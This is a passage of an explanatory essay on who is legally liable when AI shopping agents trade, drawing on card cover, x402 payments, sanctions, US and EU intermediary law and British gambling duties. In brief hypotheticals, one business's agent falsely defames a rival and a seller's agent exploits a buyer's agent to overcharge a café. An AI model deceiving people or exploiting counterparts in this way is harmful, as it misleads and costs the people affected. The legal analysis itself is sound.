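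American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced that it would itself pay for some mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms and says the company will provide the cover "in the future". The cardholder must have a US credit card issued by American Express. The agent must be registered with the company, use its developer kit, and have sent it the purchase instruction that the cardholder approved. If the purchase departs from that instruction, the cardholder first tries to return the goods where possible. American Express then covers the full amount and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error.

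A claim for the $1,300 tickets would be easy, since the limit was $1,000. A claim may fail if the instruction was subjective or nobody can verify it, and the terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples. "As close to the main stage as possible" is in between, because someone could check it against a list of the seats then on sale, if anyone had kept one. The cardholder doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but American Express can change the terms at any time and can suspend or limit purchases by agents.

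American Express is in a better position than Visa to make such an offer. It runs the network and also issues many of the cards on it, so it can choose to reimburse its own customer and absorb the loss. Visa does not issue cards, so a similar promise from Visa would have to specify which bank or merchant pays. Registration also lets American Express limit its costs by refusing to deal with agents that make too many mistakes. This gives agent providers that want access to its cardholders a reason to fix their products.

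In November, American Express called ChatGPT Wallet the first integration with its developer kit, Pogorelec reported. Wallet users approve each purchase, so few are likely to need the cover yet. It is also unclear whether a purchase could depart from the user's instruction if the user had reviewed and approved that basket.

### Payment inside a web request

Web standards have long reserved a code, 402, for "payment required", and x402 uses it. Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast that costs five cents. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, the currency and the blockchain address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and resends the request with it attached. The server checks the authorisation, has the payment recorded on the blockchain and returns the forecast. All this can take a few seconds. The agent needs a digital wallet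 with money in it but no account with the seller.

Most sellers would rather not run blockchain software, so they use an x402 facilitator, a service that checks and settles these payments. It verifies that the signature is valid, the amount matches the seller's terms and the wallet holds enough money. It then submits the transfer to the blockchain and tells the seller whether it succeeded. In an ordinary fixed-price payment, the facilitator never holds the money, and it can't change the amount or the recipient because the payer's signature covers both. It can refuse to process the payment, which a neutral conduit would not do.

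Chargebacks exist because card networks bind the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank to common rules, which can require one bank to return money to the other. An x402 payment goes directly from one wallet to another, and no network can order its return. The seller can choose to send a refund as a new payment. x402 payments commonly use USDC, a digital dollar issued by Circle. Circle can freeze coins at a particular address, but freezing them doesn't return them to the buyer. Britain's rule requiring banks to reimburse many victims of transfer fraud doesn't cover crypto payments.

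This hardly matters for a five-cent forecast. But an agent caught in a loop could buy the same forecast 100,000 times overnight and spend $5,000, and each payment would be valid on its own. The x402 facilitator could see the pattern. Google and Coinbase have published an extension that combines the two protocols, which would give the user a mandate as proof that the agent had exceeded its budget. Still, no card network would be involved to act on that proof, so the user would have to either persuade the seller to refund the money or go to court.

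Coinbase began to hand over the protocol in September 2025, when it and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced plans for an x402 Foundation. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would host the new body. Coinbase still runs its own x402 facilitator.

The number of x402 payments is a poor guide to how much agents buy. In October 2025, payments surged as speculators used the protocol to obtain a new crypto token called PING. Activity later fell. In March 2026 the blockchain data firm Artemis put the volume at about $28,000 a day and judged roughly half of the transactions to be artificial, such as people trading with themselves. An x402 facilitator with a duty to monitor would therefore have to look for harm among payments that are typically worth a few cents and often aren't genuine trade.

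### Sanctions and strict liability

US sanctions law already gives payment firms a strong reason to check who is paying whom. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps lists of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and some entries include crypto addresses. Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know the other party was listed. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

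Suppose a US company's agent buys the five-cent forecast from a seller whose address is on the list. The company has broken the rules even though no employee chose the seller or knew of the purchase. A US-based x402 facilitator that settled the payment could also be liable. OFAC would be very unlikely to pursue a single payment of this size, and it considers what a company knew and how well it tried to comply. But an agent can make thousands of such payments before anyone looks at the seller, so it is sensible to check each address before paying.

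Coinbase's hosted x402 facilitator screens transactions against OFAC's lists and runs "know your transaction" checks, which look for links between an address and known theft, fraud or other crime. These checks examine the wallets, not the quality of the purchase, so a payment for a useless forecast, or for one the user never wanted, would pass if neither address was flagged.

Sellers choose their x402 facilitator, or can settle payments themselves. A seller who wants to avoid screening can therefore use a service that doesn't offer it. The blockchain will still process the payment, and the buyer's agent may not notice the difference. Coinbase can keep a sanctioned seller off its own service but not off the protocol. The foundation that maintains x402 doesn't process payments. US prosecutors raised the question of how far the author of a payment protocol can be criminally liable for what its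 users do in the case of Tornado Cash, a crypto protocol for hiding the source of funds.

OFAC has already penalised a crypto payment firm for checking only one side of its transactions. BitPay, a US company that lets merchants accept cryptocurrency, screened the merchants but not their customers. It did not use the information it received about many of those customers to block them, even when their internet addresses placed them in countries such as Iran and Cuba. In 2021 BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 over 2,102 transactions worth about $129,000 in total. An x402 facilitator may have less information, because it deals with the seller's server and may never see the buyer's internet address. Even the address the seller sees may belong to the data centre where the agent runs.

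## Twitter, Cox and Amazon, three companies that said they were neutral

Sanctions law is unusually strict. For most other harms, an intermediary in the United States is liable for what its users do only under the rules on secondary liability, which cover helping, inducing or failing to stop someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court applied such rules in favour of Twitter in 2023 and the internet provider Cox in 2026. An agent marketplace operator that claims to be a neutral conduit will probably cite both rulings.

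### Twitter and the Istanbul nightclub attack

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from those who aid and abet it. The family argued that ISIS had used the companies' sites for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. The family also alleged that the companies knew this but removed too little ISIS material, and that their algorithms recommended it to people likely to be interested.

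The justices assumed these allegations were true and still ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A company that knows some of its customers are terrorists and does little about it has not participated in this sense, because US law seldom holds people liable for doing nothing. Truth on the Market's *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's example of someone who watches a robbery and fails to call the police. People can be liable for inaction if an independent duty requires them to act, but the family could not point to one.

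The sites had also treated ISIS like everyone else. Anyone could open an account, and the algorithms matched posts to viewers whatever the posts were about. Thomas described the relationship as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", according to *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023), on Amy Howe's blog. The family also did not allege that ISIS had used the sites to plan this attack. If general support were enough, the companies would be liable for every ISIS attack.

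The Court contrasted the case with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), about a woman who lived with a burglar and for years kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. After he killed a man during a burglary, a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, although she had no part in it. Her help was deliberate, and the burglaries depended on it.

An agent marketplace that ranks and matches all listings by the same method is in much the same position as Twitter, even if its operator knows that some sellers must be frauds. Charging every seller the same fee probably changes little. The family alleged that Google shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but the complaint gave no amount, and the Court said it could have been as little as $50. Escrow is riskier for the operator, because releasing a buyer's money to a seller already known to be a fraud is an act rather than an omission. An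 operator that taught a dishonest seller how to avoid its filters would be close to the burglar's bookkeeper.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the ruling "narrow in important respects" because it rested on this family's allegations, and better evidence could produce a different result. A legislature can also create the duty to act that was missing here, as many have for banks and bookmakers.

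### What Cox had to intend

Cox went further in one respect, because it kept serving specific accounts after hearing that someone was using them to pirate music. It provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used for infringement. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and could permanently cut off a subscriber after 13 notices. In that period, it ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, but to hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

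The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in March 2026. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts. The file-sharing company Grokster, for example, had marketed its software as a tool for copying music.
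- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder did not meet this test in 1984, because people also used it to record programmes and watch them later.

Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it does not satisfy either test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. She gave the example of a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the company can sell him one without fear of liability. Sotomayor would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route. Cox would still not have been liable under her approach because the notices identified a connection, which a whole household or university might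 share, not the person using it.

An agent marketplace usually knows more than Cox did about who is infringing. Its users tend to have individual accounts, as White & Case's *The Cox effect* points out about online shops, so a complaint about a listing leads to a particular seller. The law firm thinks courts may consider this when deciding what a marketplace intended. It also warns marketplaces about promoting sellers or their goods. In a 2025 case, the owner of the "Baby Shark" brand accused Alibaba of giving sellers of counterfeits "Gold Supplier" and "Verified Supplier" badges and of advertising their goods, and a New York court let the claim proceed. Since *Cox*, the brand would also have to show that Alibaba meant to help the infringers. A badge awarded automatically to every seller with a paid account is weak evidence of that intent, much weaker than an employee's decision to promote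 a listing known to be pirated.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that two trial courts have already let claims proceed despite *Cox*. Both courts had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In one case, book authors accused NVIDIA of distributing scripts whose only purpose was to download a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the scripts belonged to a general-purpose toolkit with many lawful uses, but the court considered the scripts separately. An agent marketplace could lose the same argument over one specialised matching tool. In the other case, a photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The court said Cox was different because it had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowing about infringement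 and doing too little to stop it is not enough for liability, so an appeals court may disagree.

Fees matter more under a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this doctrine applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if the company does not know about the infringement. An appeals court had cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An agent marketplace that takes 5% of each sale and can suspend any seller is much more exposed, because if an agent sold pirated market reports there, the operator would earn money from each infringing sale.

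*Cox* is a copyright ruling and does not settle claims over fraud or counterfeits. Under US trademark law, a marketplace can be liable if it keeps serving a seller it knows is offering counterfeits. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the marketplace must know about particular listings, not just that there are fakes on its site. Complaints therefore matter more to the operator in a trademark case than in a copyright case.

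Secondary liability depends on someone else having committed a wrong, which complicates cases where the traders are software. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user may have done too little to count as the infringer. A marketplace that supplied the copying agents could then argue that it had not helped any wrongdoer. Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it chose. Without some such method, the agents' autonomy could protect both the users and the marketplace operator from liability.

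### Section 230 and messages that agents write

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, protects online services from claims over what other people say on them. A court may not treat the service as the "publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) explains that if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible, not Meta. The protection generally applies even if the service knew about the post. It doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so it could not have helped Cox.

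A service loses Section 230's protection for content that it helped to create or develop. Many courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The site was not responsible for discriminatory preferences that users typed into an open text box, but it could be responsible for a search system it had designed to filter homes by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

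Suppose the chair-hire company's agent falsely tells the couple's agent that a rival hire company rents out stolen furniture, and the rival sues the marketplace that carried the message. Section 230 defines a content provider as a person or entity responsible, at least in part, for creating the information. An agent is neither, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* observes that the user, the developer and the model all fit the definition poorly. A court could still treat the message as the hire company's, because the company used the agent as its salesman. The technology site Techdirt reported that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a comparable view of the federal hacking law, under which a person, not the agent, gains access to a computer. The company that supplied the agent might also be partly responsible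 for the message. In either case, the marketplace has a good defence as long as it did not help write the message.

That changes if the marketplace's own agent makes the accusation. Lawfare illustrates the distinction with the social network X and its chatbot, Grok. X can argue that a misleading war video came from a user, but when Grok answers a question about whether the video is real, the platform is producing new information. So is a marketplace agent that summarises offers, recommends a seller or bargains for a buyer.

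The operator could reply that a language model only predicts likely words from material other people wrote, which makes it a neutral tool like a search engine's autocomplete. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that some commentators favour this argument. It is plausible when the agent repeats a seller's claim almost word for word, but not when it invents an accusation, because no one else wrote the accusation. As of August 2026, courts had yet to settle how Section 230 applies to such tools, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A federal court in California has held in two cases against Meta that tools which enhance or revise advertisements may fall outside Section 230's protection, depending on the facts. A Munich court, applying German law, went further and treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content. The summaries had linked two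 publishers to scams, although none of the cited pages did so, according to Techdirt.

US appeals courts disagree about whether platforms are protected from liability when they rank and match content. In 2019 the Second Circuit protected Facebook's recommendation of terrorist content because the algorithm applied the same objective factors to everything. In 2024 the Third Circuit refused to protect TikTok after its algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge", because the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. A registry that lists every chair supplier by distance is therefore safer than one that chooses a supplier from what it knows about the buyer.

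Even a company with a good defence may now have to spend more to prove it, which will be hardest for small operators. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that loses its first attempt to use the defence therefore cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for making companies fight long and expensive cases.

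Section 230 also has little to do with many of the ways a trade can go wrong. If a marketplace promises to hold $900 in escrow until the chairs arrive but releases it early, the buyer's complaint is that the marketplace broke its own promise. That complaint doesn't depend on treating the marketplace as the publisher of the seller's listing.

### Amazon and three dangerous products

Amazon argued that it was not responsible for products other companies sold on its site. In most US states, anyone in the business of selling a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The dispute was over whether Amazon counted as a seller.

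| Case | Injury | Who stored and shipped the product | Why Amazon could or could not be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolger v. Amazon*, California appeals court, 2020 | A laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer | Amazon | Could be: Amazon controlled the sale from the listing to delivery |
| *Loomis v. Amazon*, California appeals court, 2021 | A hoverboard caught fire and burned the buyer | The outside seller | Could be: Amazon took the order and payment, earned a fee and controlled contact between buyer and seller |
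| *Amazon v. McMillan*, Texas Supreme Court, 2021 | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | Could not be: Amazon never owned the remote control |

The battery and the remote control reached their buyers in almost the same way. Outside companies owned both products, and Amazon stored them in its warehouses, took the payments and shipped them. The results differed because the two states define a seller differently. The Texas court read its state's statute to cover only those who give up legal title to a product at some point in the chain of distribution. The outside seller had kept title to the remote control until the sale, so Amazon was not a seller under the statute, however much of the transaction it had managed.

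California courts pay less attention to title and more to a company's part in bringing the product to the buyer, and to whether holding it liable would serve the purposes of the rule. A company that can remove a seller from its site can press that seller to make products safer. It can also spread the cost of injuries over many sales, and it may be the only company the victim can reach. The battery's seller, for example, was based in Hong Kong and never appeared in court. In *Loomis*, the court then held that a marketplace can be part of the chain of distribution without storing the product. Neither California decision ended the case, because the buyers still had to prove that the products were defective.

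Suppose the wedding couple's agent uses a marketplace to buy a patio heater, which catches fire. Under the Texas rule, the operator can rank sellers, match them with buyers, charge fees and hold money in escrow without becoming a seller, as long as it never owns the heater. In California, an operator that does all this and makes the two agents communicate through its servers looks a lot like Amazon in *Loomis*, while a registry that only returns the address of the seller's agent does not. If the operator's own agent chose the heater, the couple could also argue that the operator controlled the sale, although none of the three cases involved such an agent.

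Section 230 did not protect Amazon in *Bolger* because the buyer's claim concerned Amazon's part in selling the battery and did not depend on the content of the seller's listing. Strict liability would be harder to apply to much of what agents sell one another, such as data or research, because US courts usually require proof of negligence when a service goes wrong.

### European rules for hosts and marketplaces

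The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, exempts intermediaries from liability for users' illegal content if they meet conditions that depend on the service. One company may therefore have to meet different conditions for different parts of its business.

| Class | Main conditions for the exemption | Possible example among agents |
|---|---|---|
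| Mere conduit, which transmits information | It does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content | A relay that passes on messages to an address the sender chose |
| Caching, which keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission | It does not change the information, and removes its copy on learning that the original is gone | A service that keeps recent copies of agent cards |
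| Hosting, which stores information for users | It does not know of the illegal content, or removes it quickly after finding out | A registry or marketplace that stores listings |

An operator that decides which seller's agent receives a buyer's request has chosen the recipient, so it cannot belong to the most protected class. It may still qualify as a host for the listings it stores, but it must then act once it learns that one is illegal. Escrow falls outside all three classes because holding money is not storing or transmitting information.

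The DSA forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on operators to monitor what users store or transmit, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order an operator to deal with specific content. An operator that chooses to look for fraud in good faith does not lose its liability exemption for doing so, but it has to act on what it finds.

Marketplaces where consumers can buy from businesses have a further duty. Before a business can sell there, the operator must collect its name, address, contact details, identification, payment account and any trade register number. The operator must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and must suspend a seller that does not correct inaccurate information. Most small companies are exempt. This duty would supply the address needed for a lawsuit, which a signed agent card lacks. It would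 not help a business whose agent buys from another business on a marketplace closed to consumers.

The hosting exemption also depends on how the operator behaves towards its sellers. The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay over counterfeits and other infringing goods, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the data in the offers. Helping sellers improve the presentation of particular offers, or promoting those offers, can count as an active role, but storing offers, setting the terms of service and charging for the service are not enough alone. Even a passive host loses the exemption if it knew facts that should have alerted a careful business to the illegality and did not act.

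For an agent marketplace, fees therefore count for less under this test than under American vicarious liability. An operator's agent clearly plays an active role if it rewrites a seller's offer so that buyers' agents will choose it. Ordinary ranking probably does not count as an active role, because the Court held in a 2021 case about YouTube that automated recommendations alone did not show that the platform knew of particular illegal videos. It is less certain whether an operator's agent plays an active role when it reads each offer and argues for one of them. The company's staff may not know about the offer, but the company controls what its agent does.

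In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for hosts does not cover breaches of data protection law. The case began on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, where an unidentified person posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Hosts normally have to remove such material promptly, and Russmedia did so within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied the advertisement. A Romanian court first awarded the woman €7,000, and an appeal court then cleared Russmedia because it was merely a host.

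The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) that Russmedia was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, for example about a person's sex life or health, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take steps to stop other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully. Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption in the older directive. According to Matheson's *GDPR liability of online marketplaces for user-published advertisements*, the same is true of the DSA, which replaced that part of the directive.

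WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls this a departure from the long-standing law on hosts. It is also hard to reconcile in practice with the ban on general monitoring, because an operator can find sensitive advertisements only by examining every advertisement. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the ruling as covering marketplaces that use the personal data in advertisements for their own commercial purposes. A marketplace that uses its listings to improve its ranking or train its own agents could well qualify. When an agent submits a listing about a person, the operator would have to establish whether that person is the agent's principal. A signed record like an AP2 mandate could help, provided the operator had checked who held the key.

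### Software as a product

A new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, or damage to a consumer's property or data. Agent providers are the obvious defendants, and so is a marketplace operator that supplies its own agent. If that agent wrongly deleted a user's family photographs while looking for a receipt, the operator could not defend itself by claiming to be a neutral conduit, because it would be the manufacturer.

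An operator that only lets others sell is further down the list. It can be liable as a distributor would be only if two conditions hold. First, its site must present the product, or otherwise enable the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the operator or someone under its control is supplying it. Second, the victim must be unable to identify a responsible company in the EU, and the operator must fail to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. An operator can therefore best protect itself by keeping good records of its sellers. A company that stores and ships goods for others, as Amazon did with the laptop battery, can be liable separately if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there.

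The average-consumer test is hard to apply when an agent does the shopping. The couple buying a patio heater may never see the marketplace's page, and may base their beliefs about the supplier entirely on a message such as "I found one for $180". If the marketplace's own agent sent that message, they could easily think the marketplace was the seller. If their usual shopping agent sent it, they may not know the marketplace was involved.

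The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a user's agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, or a buyer pays $900 to a chair-hire company that doesn't exist, they lose money but suffer no injury or damage to property or data. They would have to rely on their contracts, card protections or national negligence law.

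## Bookmakers and their duties to watch for cheating and harm

Gambling losses are purely financial too, but British law requires bookmakers to watch for customers who are losing too much and to step in. Bookmakers must also watch for cheating. These duties are conditions of the licence they need to offer betting in Britain, and the regulator, the Gambling Commission, enforces them.

A bookmaker takes the other side of each bet, so it does more than carry messages. When a customer bets £10 on a horse at four to one, the bookmaker pays £40 in winnings if the horse wins and keeps the £10 if it loses. A betting exchange is closer to an agent marketplace. It matches a customer who wants to back the horse with another who wants to bet against it, and takes a commission. The *Gambling Act 2005* calls such a firm a betting intermediary and requires it to have a licence, as a bookmaker must, even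 though a large exchange such as Betfair could say that it only brings bettors together.

### What a licence requires

An online betting firm must verify who a customer is before the customer can gamble. Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer identity verification*, the firm needs at least the customer's name, address and date of birth.

From the day the account opens, the firm must monitor it for signs of harm. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* lists the minimum to track: how much the customer spends, the pattern of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of tools for managing gambling, and signs from the account. The firm must match its response to what it finds. It might first send a message, then stop sending bonus offers, and finally close the account. Strong signs of harm must trigger an automated response, which a member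 of staff reviews and the customer can contest.

A firm must check that the number of customers it contacts is at least in line with the published rate of problem gambling for that kind of betting, so it can't satisfy the rules by looking and finding nobody. If it hires another company to run part of the service, it remains responsible for the monitoring. A firm that breaks these rules risks a fine, the loss of its licence and prosecution.

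In March 2023 the Gambling Commission announced that William Hill's businesses would pay £19.2 million, then a record, for failures to protect customers and to prevent money laundering. One customer opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. Another 331 people had excluded themselves from a sister brand, Mr Green, but could still gamble with William Hill. In an earlier investigation of online casinos, the Commission obtained £4.5 million from four firms, at least one of which had also broken the money-laundering rules (Gambling Commission, 2019).

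### Suspicious bets

A bookmaker has its own reasons to look for cheating, since it has to pay out if a tennis player agrees to lose a match and the player's friends bet on the result. On an exchange, the customer who took the other side of the bet bears the loss, so the exchange has less to lose. Both must follow the Gambling Commission's *Reporting suspicion of offences etc*, which requires a firm to tell the Commission what it knows or suspects about gambling offences. For listed sports, the firm must also tell the governing body about suspected breaches of that body's betting rules. That duty expressly includes firms that only "facilitate the making or acceptance of bets between others".

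Each bookmaker sees only its own bets, and a fixer can spread money across several. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), a trade body, therefore pools reports from its more than 90 member companies. A member that notices suspicious betting, such as a rush of large bets from new accounts on an obscure match, tells IBIA, which asks other members whether they have seen it too. If the betting still looks suspicious, IBIA alerts the sport and the relevant authorities. Stock exchanges and prediction markets also watch for suspicious trading, though under different rules.

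IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) counts 300 alerts in 2025, up from 232 the year before. The association monitors more than 1.5 million matches a year, or about 5,000 for each alert. It attributes the increase to wider coverage and better analysis, so the figures don't show that fixing became more common. Alerts continued at a similar rate in 2026, with 70 in the first quarter and 76 in the second, according to IBIA's *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026).

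Bets can also shift when news of an injury leaks out, so an alert does not prove fixing. Investigators still have to find out who placed the bets and whom they know. In 2025, sports bodies and other authorities announced sanctions against 24 players, teams and officials in cases that used IBIA's data and involved 54 corrupt matches. IBIA represents betting companies and has an interest in showing that licensed firms catch fixers, but in these cases, at least, somebody else weighed the evidence.

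The Commission can also cancel a bet it finds "substantially unfair", for example because one party gave false information or should have known the event was fixed. Everyone then gets back what they paid, including any commission. The Commission normally has six months from the result to cancel a bet, and it can freeze payment for 14 days at a time while it considers the case.

### Calvert and the promise to exclude him

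Customers who sue betting firms themselves have had much less success. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, won about £50,000 a year from betting between 2000 and 2005. Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* reports that he had become a pathological gambler by June 2006, when he asked William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. An employee assured him that he didn't need to do anything more, but never put the bar in place. Calvert lost about £2 million over the rest of the year, including more than £347,000 betting on the United States to win the Ryder Cup, a golf tournament.

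The trial judge refused to hold that bookmakers owe a general duty of care to known problem gamblers. He accepted that such a customer was likely to come to harm if nobody stepped in. But gambling problems range from mild to severe, and he did not expect a bookmaker to make what amounted to a medical diagnosis. He also thought that a duty to restrain customers who had not asked for help would intrude on their freedom, and would let them keep their winnings while reclaiming their losses. Another judge agreed with this reasoning in the High Court case *The Ritz Hotel Casino Limited v Noora Al Daher* (2014). Al Daher had lost £2 million in one evening, during which the casino raised her limit from £1.7 million at her request.

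Calvert had a stronger case because he *had* asked for help. William Hill agreed to his request, and so took on a duty to keep him from betting with it by telephone for six months. It broke that duty, but he recovered nothing because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though more slowly.

According to Litigation Letter's *Gambling debts*, Calvert's side argued on appeal that common sense makes anyone who breaks an undertaking responsible for the direct consequences. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2008. William Hill had agreed to stop Calvert from betting with it by telephone, not from gambling altogether, so the court took into account the bets he would probably have placed elsewhere. An uncomfortable result is that a customer with a worse addiction can recover less from the bookmaker that failed to keep him out, because he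 is more likely to find another one.

### Gibson and what Betfair knew

Lee Gibson, a landlord with a large property portfolio, lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's exchange between 2009 and 2019. He had his own VIP manager, and his betting set off repeated money-laundering checks. The Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025) describes one check, in June 2018, when his losses were around £1 million. Betfair suspended the account and said in an internal email that it was "a long way off" being comfortable with the source of his wealth. Gibson sent more details of his income and property sales, and Betfair reopened the account. When his manager asked, Gibson said he was comfortable with his spending.

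The High Court dismissed his claim in 2024. It found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler, because he had hidden the problem and shown he could afford his losses. It also found that Betfair had not broken its licence conditions and owed him no relevant duty of care. As in *Calvert*, the judge thought the claimant would have gambled the money elsewhere.

Gibson also argued that Betfair's contract with him included a promise to comply with its licence. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the judge disagreed and cited a 2023 government White Paper, under which a firm's duties to prevent harm are not generally part of its contract with the customer.

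The Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal on December 8, 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) called this "welcome reassurance" for the industry, but the court decided less than the High Court had. It upheld the finding about Betfair's knowledge and declined to rule on duty of care, negligence or causation because it did not need to. It also rejected the argument that a breach of licence conditions makes every bet void.

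The court also left open whether firms today could identify a problem gambler from data alone, which the trial judge had found very difficult in Gibson's time. The licence rules before 2019 were relatively undemanding, but firms must now track spending, time and behaviour from the first day, so they will find it harder to argue that they could not have known a customer was a problem gambler.

### Answering to the regulator but not to the customer

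A British betting firm can therefore owe its regulator extensive duties to monitor customers but have almost none that a customer can enforce in court. Parliament created much of this gap through the Gambling Act, under which breaking the Commission's code does not by itself make a firm liable to a civil claim, although a court can take the code into account.

The Commission also has less to prove. When a William Hill customer spent £23,000 in 20 minutes, the Commission could penalise the company without asking whether the customer would have spent the money somewhere else, which is the question Calvert lost on. But a penalty doesn't in itself repay the customer, and the regulator has to find out what happened before it can impose one.

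### An agent that keeps overpaying

Suppose a café owner's agent buys coffee beans every week on an agent marketplace. One seller's agent has learned that the café's agent always accepts the third offer, so it opens with a high price. The café ends up paying $40 a week more than other buyers for the same beans. Each invoice looks reasonable to the owner, who can't see what others pay, but the marketplace operator can see it because the bargaining crosses its servers.

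If the owner sued and a court followed the gambling cases, she would start in a better position than Gibson because she has hidden nothing. Concern for the customer's freedom would also count for less because, unlike Gibson, who chose to bet, she never chose to overpay, and a warning from the operator would leave her free to carry on. Suspending the agent without asking her would be more intrusive, since she needs beans on Monday and may have told it to pay extra for early delivery.

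The objection about keeping winnings and reclaiming losses is harder for the owner to answer, because she would keep the savings whenever her agent struck a good bargain. Causation would depend on what the operator should have done. If the operator should have suspended the agent, it can argue, as William Hill did, that the agent would have made the same mistake on another marketplace. That argument is much weaker if the operator should have warned her. Unlike Gibson, who knew he was losing money, she did not know she was overpaying, and a warning would probably have led her to change the agent's settings or replace it.

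Her claim would be strongest if the marketplace had promised to alert her to unusually high prices, and she switched the alerts on but never received one. She could then compare herself to Calvert, who asked William Hill to exclude him. An operator that offers no alerts would be safer in court, which discourages operators from offering them.

A licence could remove that problem by requiring every operator to check for such patterns. If it were modelled on the British rules, the operator would track measurable signs, such as how an agent's prices compare with those other buyers pay, and ask the principal about them rather than the agent making the mistakes. The operator could not tell from prices alone whether the café was overpaying or paying extra for faster delivery, but it would not need to know before asking, just as British betting firms don't have to diagnose addiction before they contact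 a customer.

### Who profits from the loss

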